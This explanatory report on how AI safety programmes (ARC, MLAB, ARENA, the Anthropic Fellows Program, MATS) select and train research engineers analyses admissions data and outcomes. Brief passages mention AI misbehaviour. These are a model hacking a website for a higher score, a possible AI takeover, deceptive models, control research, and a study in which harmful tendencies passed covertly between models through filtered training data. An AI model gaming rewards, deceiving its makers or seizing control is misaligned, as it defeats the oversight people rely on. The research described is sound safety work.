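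Even so, most individual researchers at ARC seem to need little engineering skill. The visitor describes days spent at a whiteboard arguing about combinatorics. MATS lists mathematical maturity as essential for ARC's fellows, while basic machine-learning engineering, such as running experiments on small networks, is optional. Most of the fellows' projects are theoretical, though a few involve implementing an algorithm to see how well it performs.

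ARC as a team needs engineering skill as well as mathematics. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he advertised for an engineer to lead the automation of ARC's research, since AI systems can do a growing share of the technical work, including proofs. ARC has also set up a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

### The feedback objection

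Without experiments, a theorist may spend years proving correct theorems about a definition of an agent that leaves out something important about real AI systems. Checking the proofs will not reveal the mistake, because it is in the definition. Soares conceded in 2018 that MIRI had mostly abstract arguments, and only weak support from working demonstrations, as evidence that its work had reduced anyone's confusion. He also acknowledged that keeping the results private meant less criticism from other scientists.

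Theorists get some feedback without experiments. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes looking for training methods that hold up when people try to think of a plausible story in which the method produces a model that deceives its makers. A colleague who thinks of such a story has found a serious flaw in the proposal without training anything. But a method may also hold up because nobody was imaginative enough to think of one.

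MIRI replied that people have to settle some questions before there is any system to test. Soares pointed to an essay by Yudkowsky about a world that tries to reach the Moon before it has calculus or Newton's mechanics. People in that world could launch many rockets and still lack the ideas they need to plan a route. Soares argued that researchers likewise could not yet even state the alignment problem precisely.

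Christiano makes a more practical case. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Researchers would then probably have to find an alternative within months or years, during a crisis, so he thinks they should do some of the work now. He also doubts that watching the methods fail would teach them much. A model that hacks a website to earn a higher score and one that tries to take over a government might differ mainly in how capable they are.

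These are good reasons to start early, but they do not show that any particular theory is on the right track. Newton, after all, could check his mechanics against the recorded motions of the planets. ARC now has a better answer to the objection than MIRI had in 2018, because its methods can visibly fail. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, its researchers have a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

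None of this shows that the theory makes AI safer. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers did not use logical induction and were not supposed to. ARC's algorithm depends on the weights being random, so it does not yet work on trained networks, which include every model that people use. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, admits in an overview of its agenda that nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Allowing for that, he estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

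## Bootcamps and laboratory fellowships: MLAB, ARENA and the Anthropic Fellows Program

In January 2022, 28 people attended the first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), where they built neural networks in a Berkeley office often used by staff from MIRI and ARC. The bootcamp was meant to bring people interested in alignment up to speed with modern machine-learning engineering, according to *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, by Redwood Research (a nonprofit that does empirical safety research) and Lightcone Infrastructure. The core course lasted three weeks, and participants could stay for a fourth to do a project.

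For its second course, in August 2022, Redwood Research wanted people who were "already strong programmers" and knew roughly a year's worth of university-level applied mathematics (*Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*). Applicants filled in a form, took online tests and then talked to someone at Redwood. In *Resources For the Redwood Research Triplebyte Test*, one applicant, a web developer with several years' experience, asked other forum users how to study for the coding test.

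Participants worked in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, on top of lectures and reading. In the first week they built an image-recognition network and a small imitation of PyTorch, the machine-learning library. In the second they built two language models, and in the third they practised splitting models across several processors and training them with reinforcement learning. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who helped design the course, believed people learn faster by building many small things than by reading papers or reproducing them in full, because they find out sooner whether they got something right.

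The main syllabus contained little about alignment, which surprised some participants. Shlegeris thought safety experiments require basically the same skills as understanding machine-learning systems in general. He also thought the course would suit people planning to do alignment theory, though Redwood did not claim that theorists needed it.

### Building a language model and checking it

One of the exercises was to write BERT from scratch. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, with its weights, and that can fill in a missing word in a sentence. In outline, the participant's program has to do the following:

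1. Split the sentence into words or pieces of words, and look up a list of 768 numbers for each piece.
2. Let each piece take in information from the others, a step called attention. The program calculates a score for how relevant one piece is to another, divides it by 8, and converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1.
3. Pass each piece through a small network, and repeat the second and third steps until the sentence has been through 12 layers.
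4. Give every word in the vocabulary a score for how well it fits the gap.

The participant then loads Google's weights into the new program instead of training it. If the code is right, it should give the same output as the original BERT for any sentence, apart from tiny rounding errors.

Suppose a participant forgets to divide by 8, and the scores for two pieces are 16 and 8. The correct program reduces them to 2 and 1, which become proportions of about 73% and 27%. The faulty program gives more than 99.9% to the first piece. It still runs without an error and outputs the right number of values, so the participant could easily miss the mistake without the original program to compare it with. Comparing the two layer by layer lets the participant find where they first differ.

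Of the four abilities that people call "technical", this exercise mainly trains writing and debugging software. It also teaches how a model works, and the partner who isn't typing practises reading code. It does not teach how to train or modify large models. Other MLAB exercises came closer, since participants trained BERT further on a new task. But the smaller version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the 100 billion that the AI Security Institute mentions in its advertisement for engineers.

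Research is harder in another way, because when a new experiment gives a strange result, the researcher has no correct version to check it against. Small programs also give no practice in learning large production codebases, a skill employers told MATS they wanted.

Redwood hired three of the 28 participants from the first MLAB and made an offer to a fourth, who took another job. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately, so only about nine could. Four offers from such a small group suggest that the participants could build things well enough for Redwood. But Redwood had chosen them for their programming skill, and it published no test of how much they improved.

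### ARENA

Redwood Research held no MLAB after August 2022 and said it had no plans for another. MLAB's closest successor is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. ARENA based its second course partly on Redwood's syllabus and partly on one by Jacob Hilton, who works at ARC. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave ARENA £817,200 to help people with "upskilling in ML engineering" (*Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2025).

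The eighth course, ARENA 8.0, ran in London for five weeks, from 25 May to 26 June 2026. The first week, on the basics of neural networks and PyTorch, was optional. In the second week, participants built transformers (the type of network behind BERT and nearly all later language models) and studied how they work inside. The third week covered reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and the fourth covered evaluations, which are tests of what a model can or will do. Participants spent the last week on their own projects and on looking for jobs.

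Each day began with a lecture, after which participants worked through programming exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. Some finished only about half of the material on how models work internally. Lessons on working with coding agents were among the additions participants requested most often.

ARENA had 571 applicants for this course. It used a coding test and interviews to find people who were likely to go into AI safety and had technical aptitude, especially in Python. It selected 35 people, though the same report elsewhere gives the number of offers as 30. Twenty-seven people, about one applicant in 21, started the course, and 26 finished. The test for the previous course, ARENA 7.0, was in the style of LeetCode, a website of short programming puzzles. These coding tests are the only direct measure of engineering skill that ARENA mentions in its reports on the two courses,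 and it gives no scores.

The reports include a lot of information on participants' backgrounds and their confidence before and after the course. Participants rated themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert).

| | ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 29 | 26 |
| Had or were studying for a doctorate | 7 | 12 |
| Had at least a year's work as a software engineer | 7 | 4 |
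| PyTorch, average self-rating | 4.9 before, 7.4 after | 4.3 before, 7.0 after |
| Insides of models | 3.7 before, 7.0 after | 3.7 before, 6.3 after |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 before, 7.0 after | 3.0 before, 6.0 after |
| Evaluations | 4.5 before, 7.9 after | 3.7 before, 7.3 after |

The participants in ARENA 8.0 included specialists in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and eight were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships or had recently finished one. Few had worked as software engineers, but all had passed the selection process, which illustrates why job history is a poor measure of engineering skill.

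The ratings rose for every subject in both groups, and rose even more for some specific tasks. In ARENA 8.0, average confidence in implementing PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, went from 2.9 to 7.6. At least some of these increases very likely reflect real learning, since someone who has just implemented PPO for the first time has good reason to feel more confident about doing it again.

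The size of the improvement is much harder to judge. Because people may misjudge themselves, ARENA asked participants at the end of each course how accurate their first ratings had been. In ARENA 7.0, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. Most ARENA 8.0 participants thought their first ratings had been about right. But these answers are also self-assessments, and they don't show whether the final ratings were accurate.

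ARENA also interprets the ratings differently for different groups. The ARENA 7.0 group rated themselves higher than earlier groups on two subjects, which ARENA took to fit its impression that they were unusually strong. The next group started with lower ratings, but ARENA did not conclude that they were weaker. It suggested that doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of how much they had to learn. This may well be right, but if so, the ratings measure modesty as well as skill.

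Neither report describes a comparison group. ARENA instead asked participants how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone. The average answer for ARENA 8.0, which had four weeks of teaching, was 9.6 weeks. If these estimates are right, the course more than doubled how fast participants learned, but most of them could have learned the skill without it. Some doubted they would have made the effort. One participant said the main benefit was "structure and motivation", and another said they would not have learned even a tenth of the material alone.

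The job figures are even weaker evidence of what the course taught. At the end of ARENA 8.0, six of the 26 participants were due to start full-time AI safety jobs within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for particular jobs, two of them as a direct result of ARENA. Eight more were looking for work in the field, five planned to look later, and one did not plan to. At the end of ARENA 7.0, four of 29 were being considered for particular jobs, one of them because of ARENA, and nearly all the others were looking or planned to look. Participants gave these answers on the last day of each course, so the figures don't show how many found work afterwards.

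### The Anthropic Fellows Program

The Anthropic Fellows Program asks applicants for engineering skill, which fellows then use in research. Anthropic launched it as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who began in March 2025 and were to spend six months on AI safety research, guided by its staff. The fellowship now lasts four months. Anthropic pays fellows a stipend and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, but pilot fellows were not officially its employees.

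For the Fellows Program groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic required applicants to be fluent in Python. It also looked for people who had a strong background in computer science, mathematics, physics, cybersecurity or a related field and could implement ideas quickly. Experience with language models was an advantage but not a requirement. Applicants went through technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion.

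Anthropic has kept to this approach for the fellows who start in January 2027, who do not need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the engineering school's careers office, lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement. Andy Jones described the same priorities at Anthropic in 2021, with engineering skill first and machine learning second.

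Fellows run experiments, mostly with openly available models and public services rather than Anthropic's internal systems. In one project, they had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those sequences. The second model also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with them. Anthropic reports that harmful tendencies can spread in the same way, even when the numbers are carefully filtered, but only between models built on the same base. The project took machine-learning engineering to generate and filter the data, train the second model and measure its preferences, and research taste to think of looking for such an effect.

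Another group of fellows built AI agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money. Other fellows released software that outside researchers can use to trace some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

By the autumn of 2026 the programme had taken more than 200 fellows. Over 65% had published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past groups had gone on to work full-time at Anthropic. In the earlier advertisement, Anthropic had reported that over 80% of fellows produced papers and over 40% received job offers. The lower figures do not necessarily mean the programme got worse, because a fellow can write a paper without having published it yet, or turn down an offer. The later publication figure may also include people who had only just finished.

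Anthropic runs the fellowship, judges the applicants and hires many of the fellows. It told applicants that it wanted people who would be interested in a job there, and that doing well as a fellow might show that they were suitable, so the fellowship is partly a way to assess potential employees. The hiring figure is quite good evidence that many fellows can do the work, and better evidence than ARENA's self-ratings, because Anthropic watches the fellows for four months and suffers if it hires badly. But the figure can't show where they got their skill, and a fast-growing company might hire a large share of them even if they had learned very little during the fellowship.

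Anthropic's fellowship requirements vary with the expertise it wants. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*, a fellowship for philosophers, lawyers and social scientists who will test Claude's reasoning requires a finished or nearly finished doctorate, or equivalent research experience. Applicants must also already use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in their daily work. For a parallel fellowship for scientists, machine learning experience is helpful but optional.

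### Do the programmes create skill or reveal it?

The programmes probably taught participants more about machine-learning engineering than about general programming. All three tested applicants before admitting them, and Redwood and Anthropic explicitly wanted strong programmers, so most of their participants' general programming skill must have come from elsewhere. But most ARENA participants considered themselves near-beginners in reinforcement learning, and a week of building reinforcement-learning systems very likely taught them something.

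A programme that only revealed skills its participants already had could still be useful. Employers place great trust in recommendations from people who have worked with a candidate, and a few weeks in the same office can lead to such a recommendation. When ARENA asked the 26 participants in its eighth course for their most valuable gain, 18 mentioned skills or knowledge and 12 mentioned personal connections. But if the field is short of engineers, it matters a great deal whether a course trains more of them or helps employers find existing ones.

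A practical test before and after the course would be a good start. ARENA could ask participants to repair a small model with several faults on the first day and a different model of equal difficulty on the last, then have someone mark the repairs without knowing which day they came from. ARENA would also have to decide whether to allow coding agents.

Even a large improvement on such a test would not show how much participants would have learned by themselves in the same five weeks, so a comparison group is needed. Applicants who failed the entry test would make a poor one because they were probably weaker programmers to begin with. A much better group would be the people ARENA selected who could not come, eight for its eighth course and nine for its seventh. They passed the same selection as the participants, although some may have missed the course for reasons that also affect their careers,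 such as a new job. Repeat applicants are another source of evidence, and *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis of the MATS admissions process, recommends tracking them for much the same purpose.

A lottery would give the clearest answer. If ARENA had 60 applicants it considered about equally good and only 30 places, it could draw names and test everyone a year later. If those who attended scored 70 on average and the others scored 50, the course would have made a big difference, but if the others scored 68, it would mostly have picked out people who were going to become good anyway. With only 30 people in each group, a study would miss a moderate effect (half a standard deviation) about half the time. Combining the results of three such lotteries would reduce that to less than one time in ten.

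## The MATS fellowship: who gets in, whether coding scores predict performance, and where fellows go

MATS, whose staff twice interviewed employers about hiring, has coding scores for more than 2,000 applicants to three recent programmes. For 198 of those who got in, it can compare the score with a mentor's later rating. ARENA and Anthropic have not released their applicants' coding scores.

MATS began in late 2021 as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and the initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project in Berkeley, in London or at home, guided by a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the AI Security Institute. According to MATS, each fellow in summer 2026 received housing, meals, $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months.

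MATS fellows learn mostly by doing research, whereas ARENA takes people through a syllabus of exercises. MATS tells applicants that machine learning experience helps but is not required, and that many successful fellows came from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies.

### How MATS chose its fellows in summer 2026

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applicants. Selection had three stages. Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.

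In the second stage, a language model graded each remaining applicant's materials against set criteria. For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades like this:

- Total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × personal skills
- Technical skills = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS also multiplied the research grade by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was only related to the work they were applying to do, and by 0.60 if it was distant from that work.

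Suppose each grade runs from 0 to 4. A strong engineer gets 4 for both kinds of engineering and 2 for mathematics, which gives her 3.6 for technical skills. She gets 2 for research in a related area, which MATS reduces to 1.7, and 3 for personal skills, so her total is 2.56. A second applicant gets only 1 for both kinds of engineering and 3 for mathematics, which gives her 1.4 for technical skills. But she gets 4 for directly relevant research and 3 for personal skills, so her total is 2.94, higher than the strong engineer's.

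The two engineering grades make up 28% of the total, and research makes up 50%. The engineering grades measure skill only indirectly, because the language model graded what applicants submitted about themselves. MATS chose the weights by judgement, without fitting them to data.

The roughly 600 people with the highest totals went on to the third stage, and a smaller number got there by other routes. They applied to streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors then ranked the people they wanted. They could rank more people than there were places, so being ranked did not guarantee an offer.

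### An analysis without a named author

These details come from *MATS fellow selection*, a collection of about 30 short reports dated 10 May 2026. It names no author and is not on MATS's website. It almost certainly came from MATS staff or someone working for them, because whoever wrote it had the applicants' records and the mentors' ratings, and made recommendations for the next round of selection.

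An AI system probably did much of the analysis. The technical notes to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mention a file called CLAUDE.md, where programmers leave instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. In several of the reports, the written conclusions do not match the tables above them. The tables are more reliable because they are closer to the data, but nobody outside MATS can check them.

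### What the coding scores predicted

Before the summer of 2026, MATS gave many applicants a timed programming test from CodeSignal. Other employers in AI safety have used CodeSignal too. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who had recently taken the test when applying for a job at Anthropic and sent MATS that result.

The analysis uses two statistics. The first is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

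For example, suppose three admitted applicants scored 95, 80 and 65 on a test, and four rejected applicants scored 85, 70, 60 and 40. Matching each admitted applicant with each rejected one makes 12 pairs. The applicant with 95 scored higher than all four rejected applicants, the one with 80 scored higher than three, and the one with 65 scored higher than two. The admitted applicant has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

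The second statistic is the rank correlation, rho. It runs from +1, when people rank in the same order on both measures, to −1, when the orders are opposite. If rho is near 0, you can predict little about a person's rank on one measure from their rank on the other. When there are no ties, rho is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of people and D is the sum of the squared differences between each person's two ranks. For example, if five fellows rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th for coding and 2nd, 1st, 4th, 3rd and 5th for research, D is 4 and rho is 0.8.

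MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives both statistics for the three programmes before summer 2026, all of which used the same version of the test:

| Programme | Applicants with a coding score | Of whom admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Rho with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
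| Eighth | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

People with higher coding scores were clearly more likely to get in, as expected, since the scores were part of the selection process. MATS also counted anyone it caught cheating as scoring zero, which probably raises the AUC a little. For the seventh and eighth programmes, it had no direct record of offers and had to infer who was admitted.

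Among people admitted to MATS, coding scores barely predicted mentors' ratings. Each of the three samples is small. With 57 people, a true correlation of +0.05 would come out at −0.11 or lower about one time in eight. Combining the three samples with the usual formula for correlations gives about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.23 to +0.05. Chance is therefore unlikely to be hiding a strong positive relationship among the fellows.

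MATS called this result a paradox and recommended that it drop the CodeSignal test or give it less weight.

### Other evidence from summer 2026

MATS used a custom version of the test in summer 2026. Mentors had not yet rated those fellows when MATS did the analysis, so it could only examine whom they had ranked. In MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, coding scores predicted with an AUC of 0.61 whether mentors had ranked someone who reached the third stage. Adding the coding score to the combined grades MATS already had improved the AUC only from 0.677 to 0.688.

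About 400 of these people also took a test of research taste. Adding scores from its first part raised the AUC from 0.625 to 0.676. This was a larger improvement than the coding test brought, but it could just about be due to chance. Some people cheated on the taste test and scored well, but mentors rarely ranked them.

MATS let 14 people into the third stage because their coding scores were in the top 10%, although their combined grades had not qualified them. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, mentors ranked five of the 14 (36%), compared with 19% of everyone on the empirical track who reached that stage. This is encouraging for the coding test but far from conclusive, because even if each of the 14 had only a 19% chance, mentors would rank five or more of them about one time in ten.

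MATS drew a stronger conclusion, that these 14 had "added clear value". It compared them with the 14 normally advanced applicants with the lowest combined grades. Mentors ranked none of that group. But that group averaged 0.06 on the combined scale, while the 14 good coders averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for the whole third stage. The coders were much stronger applicants on paper, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of coding skill. It is also odd that people with such good grades needed a special route.

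Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one of the MATS streams and gave its applicants a five-hour take-home test in research engineering, which 87 people completed. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a rank correlation of +0.15 between results on this test and CodeSignal scores, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to +0.36. The correlation between the test results and MATS's combined grades was +0.05.

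Both tests measure engineering skill directly, but they agree little. One possible reason is that all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which may have left few weak programmers among them. The two tests may also measure different parts of the skill. Someone who solves set problems quickly may not do best on an open-ended research task with a whole afternoon to work on it.

### Different research needs different engineering

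Mentors in different areas wanted different kinds of people. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* sorts most of the empirical streams into three areas. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Dangerous-capabilities researchers test whether a model can do harmful things, such as help someone make a weapon. Control and oversight researchers look for ways to keep a model in check even if it tries to misbehave.

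The table shows the factor by which the odds of a mentor in each area ranking an applicant changed when one grade was higher by a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) and the others stayed the same. A factor of 1 means no difference. The figures are converted from MATS's coefficients.

| Grade | Interpretability | Dangerous capabilities | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
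| Research skills | 2.25 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.26 |
| Software engineering | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.63 |
| Mathematics | 3.19 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| Personal skills | 1.23 | 0.65 | 1.58 |

Software engineering mattered most in control and oversight, where researchers may have to build a whole system of monitors around a model. Interpretability mentors strongly preferred mathematicians. MATS wrote that control and oversight mentors weighted mathematics "strongly negative", but its table shows a slight preference for mathematics.

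Mentors ranked only 41 to 60 people in each area, and MATS gives no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even the large differences reflect mentors' choices, which may not match what the work required.

MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* pooled all the areas and used a statistical model to estimate which weights would best have predicted the mentors' rankings. Research skills got 57%, mathematics 23%, software engineering 15% and personal skills 5%. Machine-learning engineering got 0%, although MATS had given it half of the technical grade.

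The pooled result does not show that AI safety mentors are indifferent to whether fellows can train a model. Within each of the three areas, a higher machine-learning grade went with better odds. The pooled result also covers only applicants who reached the third stage, and MATS had used the machine-learning grade to decide who did.

### How selection can hide the value of coding

This kind of filtering could also explain the paradox. Suppose a fellowship's applicants vary in coding skill, C, and research ability, R. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, and the two are unrelated. Each person's later performance is

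P = 0.3C + 0.5R + noise.

The noise stands for everything else that affects performance, such as luck with the project. Its variance is 0.66, which makes the total variance of P 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.66 = 1. Coding improves performance, and the correlation between the two among all applicants is 0.30.

Now the fellowship admits the 10% of applicants with the highest values of C + R. Among those fellows:

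1. Weak coders have got in only with strong research ability, so the correlation between C and R, which was zero among applicants, becomes about −0.71.
2. The variance of C shrinks from 1 to 0.585, because very weak coders rarely get in. The covariance of C and R, which measures how they vary together, is −0.415.
3. The covariance of C and P is therefore 0.3 × 0.585 − 0.5 × 0.415, or about −0.03. Dividing it by the standard deviations of C and P, which are 0.76 and 0.86, gives a correlation of about −0.05.

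The correlation has fallen from 0.30 to −0.05, although coding helps each fellow as much as before. The fellows who code better tend to be weaker researchers, which cancels out the benefit of their coding.

The coding test helps the fellowship select better performers, though someone who looked only at the fellows might well scrap it. With the original rule, the average fellow performs 0.99 standard deviations better than the average applicant. If the fellowship ignored coding and admitted the top 10% on research ability alone, the figure would drop to 0.88.

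The distortion at MATS was probably smaller than in the example, where coding skill predicts admission with an AUC of about 0.87, well above MATS's figures. To bring the AUC down to 0.73, the average of MATS's three figures, the fellowship has to give coding a bit less than half the weight it gives research ability. The correlation between coding skill and performance among fellows is then about +0.12. If coding makes no difference to performance, and research ability matters as before, the correlation is about −0.19.

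So if the coding test were useless, its correlation with ratings among the fellows should be negative rather than zero, because people who got in with poor coding scores had to be better in other ways. MATS's combined figure of −0.09 lies between −0.19 and +0.12, which would be consistent with coding helping, but less than in the example. The comparison doesn't estimate how much coding helps at MATS, because coding and research ability may well be correlated among real applicants, and nobody knows how strongly research ability affects the ratings.

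MATS may have admitted weaker programmers mainly when they were unusually committed to AI safety. Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, including commitment to the mission of AI safety, and coding scores correlated negatively with this rating in all three programmes (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). These correlations could also mean that good programmers care less about AI safety.

### What the mentors' ratings measure

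The other three qualities were domain skill, research execution, and knowledge of AI safety. None of them is engineering skill, though a fellow who could not get experiments to run would presumably do badly on research execution. The research execution rating correlated with the coding scores at −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04.

Mentors may not have judged the four qualities separately. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single common factor accounted for between 60% and 69% of the variation in the ratings. The figure would have been around 25% if the four ratings had been unrelated, and 100% if every mentor had given the same mark four times. MATS attributed this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a person colours each judgement. People who are good at one part of research may also tend to be good at the others, and the statistics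 are consistent with either explanation.

Another sign that the mentors' ratings are a rough measure is that they correlate only weakly with the scores MATS's reviewers gave fellows' research plans. MATS's *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports correlations of 0.23 in the seventh programme, 0.11 in the eighth and 0.06 in the ninth. The two need not agree, since a good plan can go wrong. But if much of a rating depends on chance or the mentor's taste, no test can predict it well. If half the variation in the ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as only 0.21.

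Nothing else in the applications predicted the ratings very well either. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined coding scores with education and, for the later two programmes, reviewers' grades for things like publications and independence. Together, these explained 8% of the variation in ratings in the seventh programme, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. (MATS wrote that the figure was below 25% every time, which is inconsistent with its table.) Even these percentages overstate how well the measures predict ratings, because with so many measures and fewer than 70 fellows in each programme, chance alone could appear to explain a tenth of the variation or more.

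MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth programme to the ninth. Fellows' skill may still have changed, because mentors change from one programme to the next, and a mentor who gets used to excellent fellows may mark later ones more harshly.

### A short test and months of research

The CodeSignal test may also measure the wrong kind of programming. Test-takers solve clear, timed problems with known answers and never work with the code again. A fellow has to decide what to build and then work with the code for three months or more, so messy early code can still slow the fellow down in the tenth week.

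MATS advises applicants to practise coding challenges if their stream will use a coding screen. A month of practice may raise an applicant's score a lot but make them only slightly better at research engineering.

MATS still uses coding tests. It told applicants to the empirical track of the programme starting in January 2027 to expect one or two assessments of research taste and technical implementation, including a coding assessment of three to five hours. A longer test may resemble research work more closely, although the five-hour test from Anthropic and OpenAI has not yet been shown to predict performance either.

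MATS could learn more from its existing arrangements by asking mentors to rate engineering separately and by following people like the 14 it advanced because of their coding scores. It could also admit a few excellent programmers with ordinary research grades and a few excellent researchers who did badly on the coding test. Comparing the two groups' later work would be much more informative than calculating another correlation among people who were good enough at both coding and research.

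### Where fellows go

MATS has surveyed its former fellows at least twice. In early to mid 2024, it received responses from 72 people, 46% of those who had attended its first four programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023). The highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a doctorate for 20%. These figures do not measure how well the respondents could program.

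Of those who answered, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, so 78% were still in the field. But "independently" may mean anything from a well-funded project to a few months between jobs.

The 78% also leaves out former fellows who did not reply. The response rate implies about 157 former fellows in total, of whom 56 said they were in the field. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were in the field, to 90%, if all of them were, but it is probably well inside that range.

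Of those who answered, 68% had published alignment research since starting MATS. The most common kind was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, which 45% had written. Of those asked about their publication, 78% said it possibly or probably would not have existed without MATS. Publications are decent evidence that someone can finish research, but a paper may have several authors, and a forum post may need no code.

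More recent figures from MATS are similar. In January 2026 it said that about 80% of former fellows worked directly in AI safety or security, and its website now gives 75% for those who attended before 2026. Neither figure comes with a definition of what counts as such work.

The second survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, and MATS could match 106 of them to one of its more recent programmes. About 64% of the 106 had published something since MATS, and about a third had a paper at a leading conference. MATS warned that people who were doing well were more likely to answer. The employment figures from this survey are hard to believe. Of 18 people from one recent group, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. Some people could count as both, but it seems more likely that MATS misclassified some employers.

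MATS also asked how the fellowship had helped them. These were the main answers:

| How MATS helped | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

MATS concluded that connections and a stronger résumé dominated the answers and that people mentioned skill less often, but skill ranks first in its table. MATS may have grouped the résumé, connections and reference together, since they have 75 mentions combined. That would be a fair point about how much of the benefit comes from being known and trusted. But respondents could choose several answers, so the 75 mentions may come from far fewer than 75 people.

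The 2024 survey had a similar result. When MATS asked how it had helped people get through hiring rounds, 49% said it had increased their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials an employer could recognise. Both surveys combined research and technical skill in one answer, so the results don't separate people who learned to choose better experiments from people who learned to run them on many machines.

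A few fellows thought they had gained less engineering skill at MATS than they would have otherwise. One had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and felt that staying would have improved their engineering more, because the job's technical problems were harder and the work at MATS was faster and less deep. Another would probably have spent the time learning to code. They did not think coding would have been useful for work at ARC, but thought it might have been useful later.

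## Gender Shades and the dispute over technical skill in AI ethics

The bootcamps, fellowships and coding scores described so far all belong to AI safety. Going through a famous AI ethics study step by step can show how much engineering research in that field takes. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that label people in photographs as male or female. The systems made very few mistakes on lighter-skinned men but mislabelled between about a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women.

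Earlier researchers had missed this. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested similar software, it used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Another team sorted everyone into Caucasian and non-Caucasian and concluded that ethnicity made no difference. These researchers could evidently run the software, but the photographs and categories they used hid the problem.

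### How the audit worked

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two sets of faces that researchers used for testing. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. The first set had 500 people, and only about 22 were women with darker skin, so a single mistake would have changed that group's error rate by more than four percentage points.

They therefore built a new dataset from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high share of women, and the countries' populations were towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The members were also public figures whose governments had posted the photographs under permissive licences.

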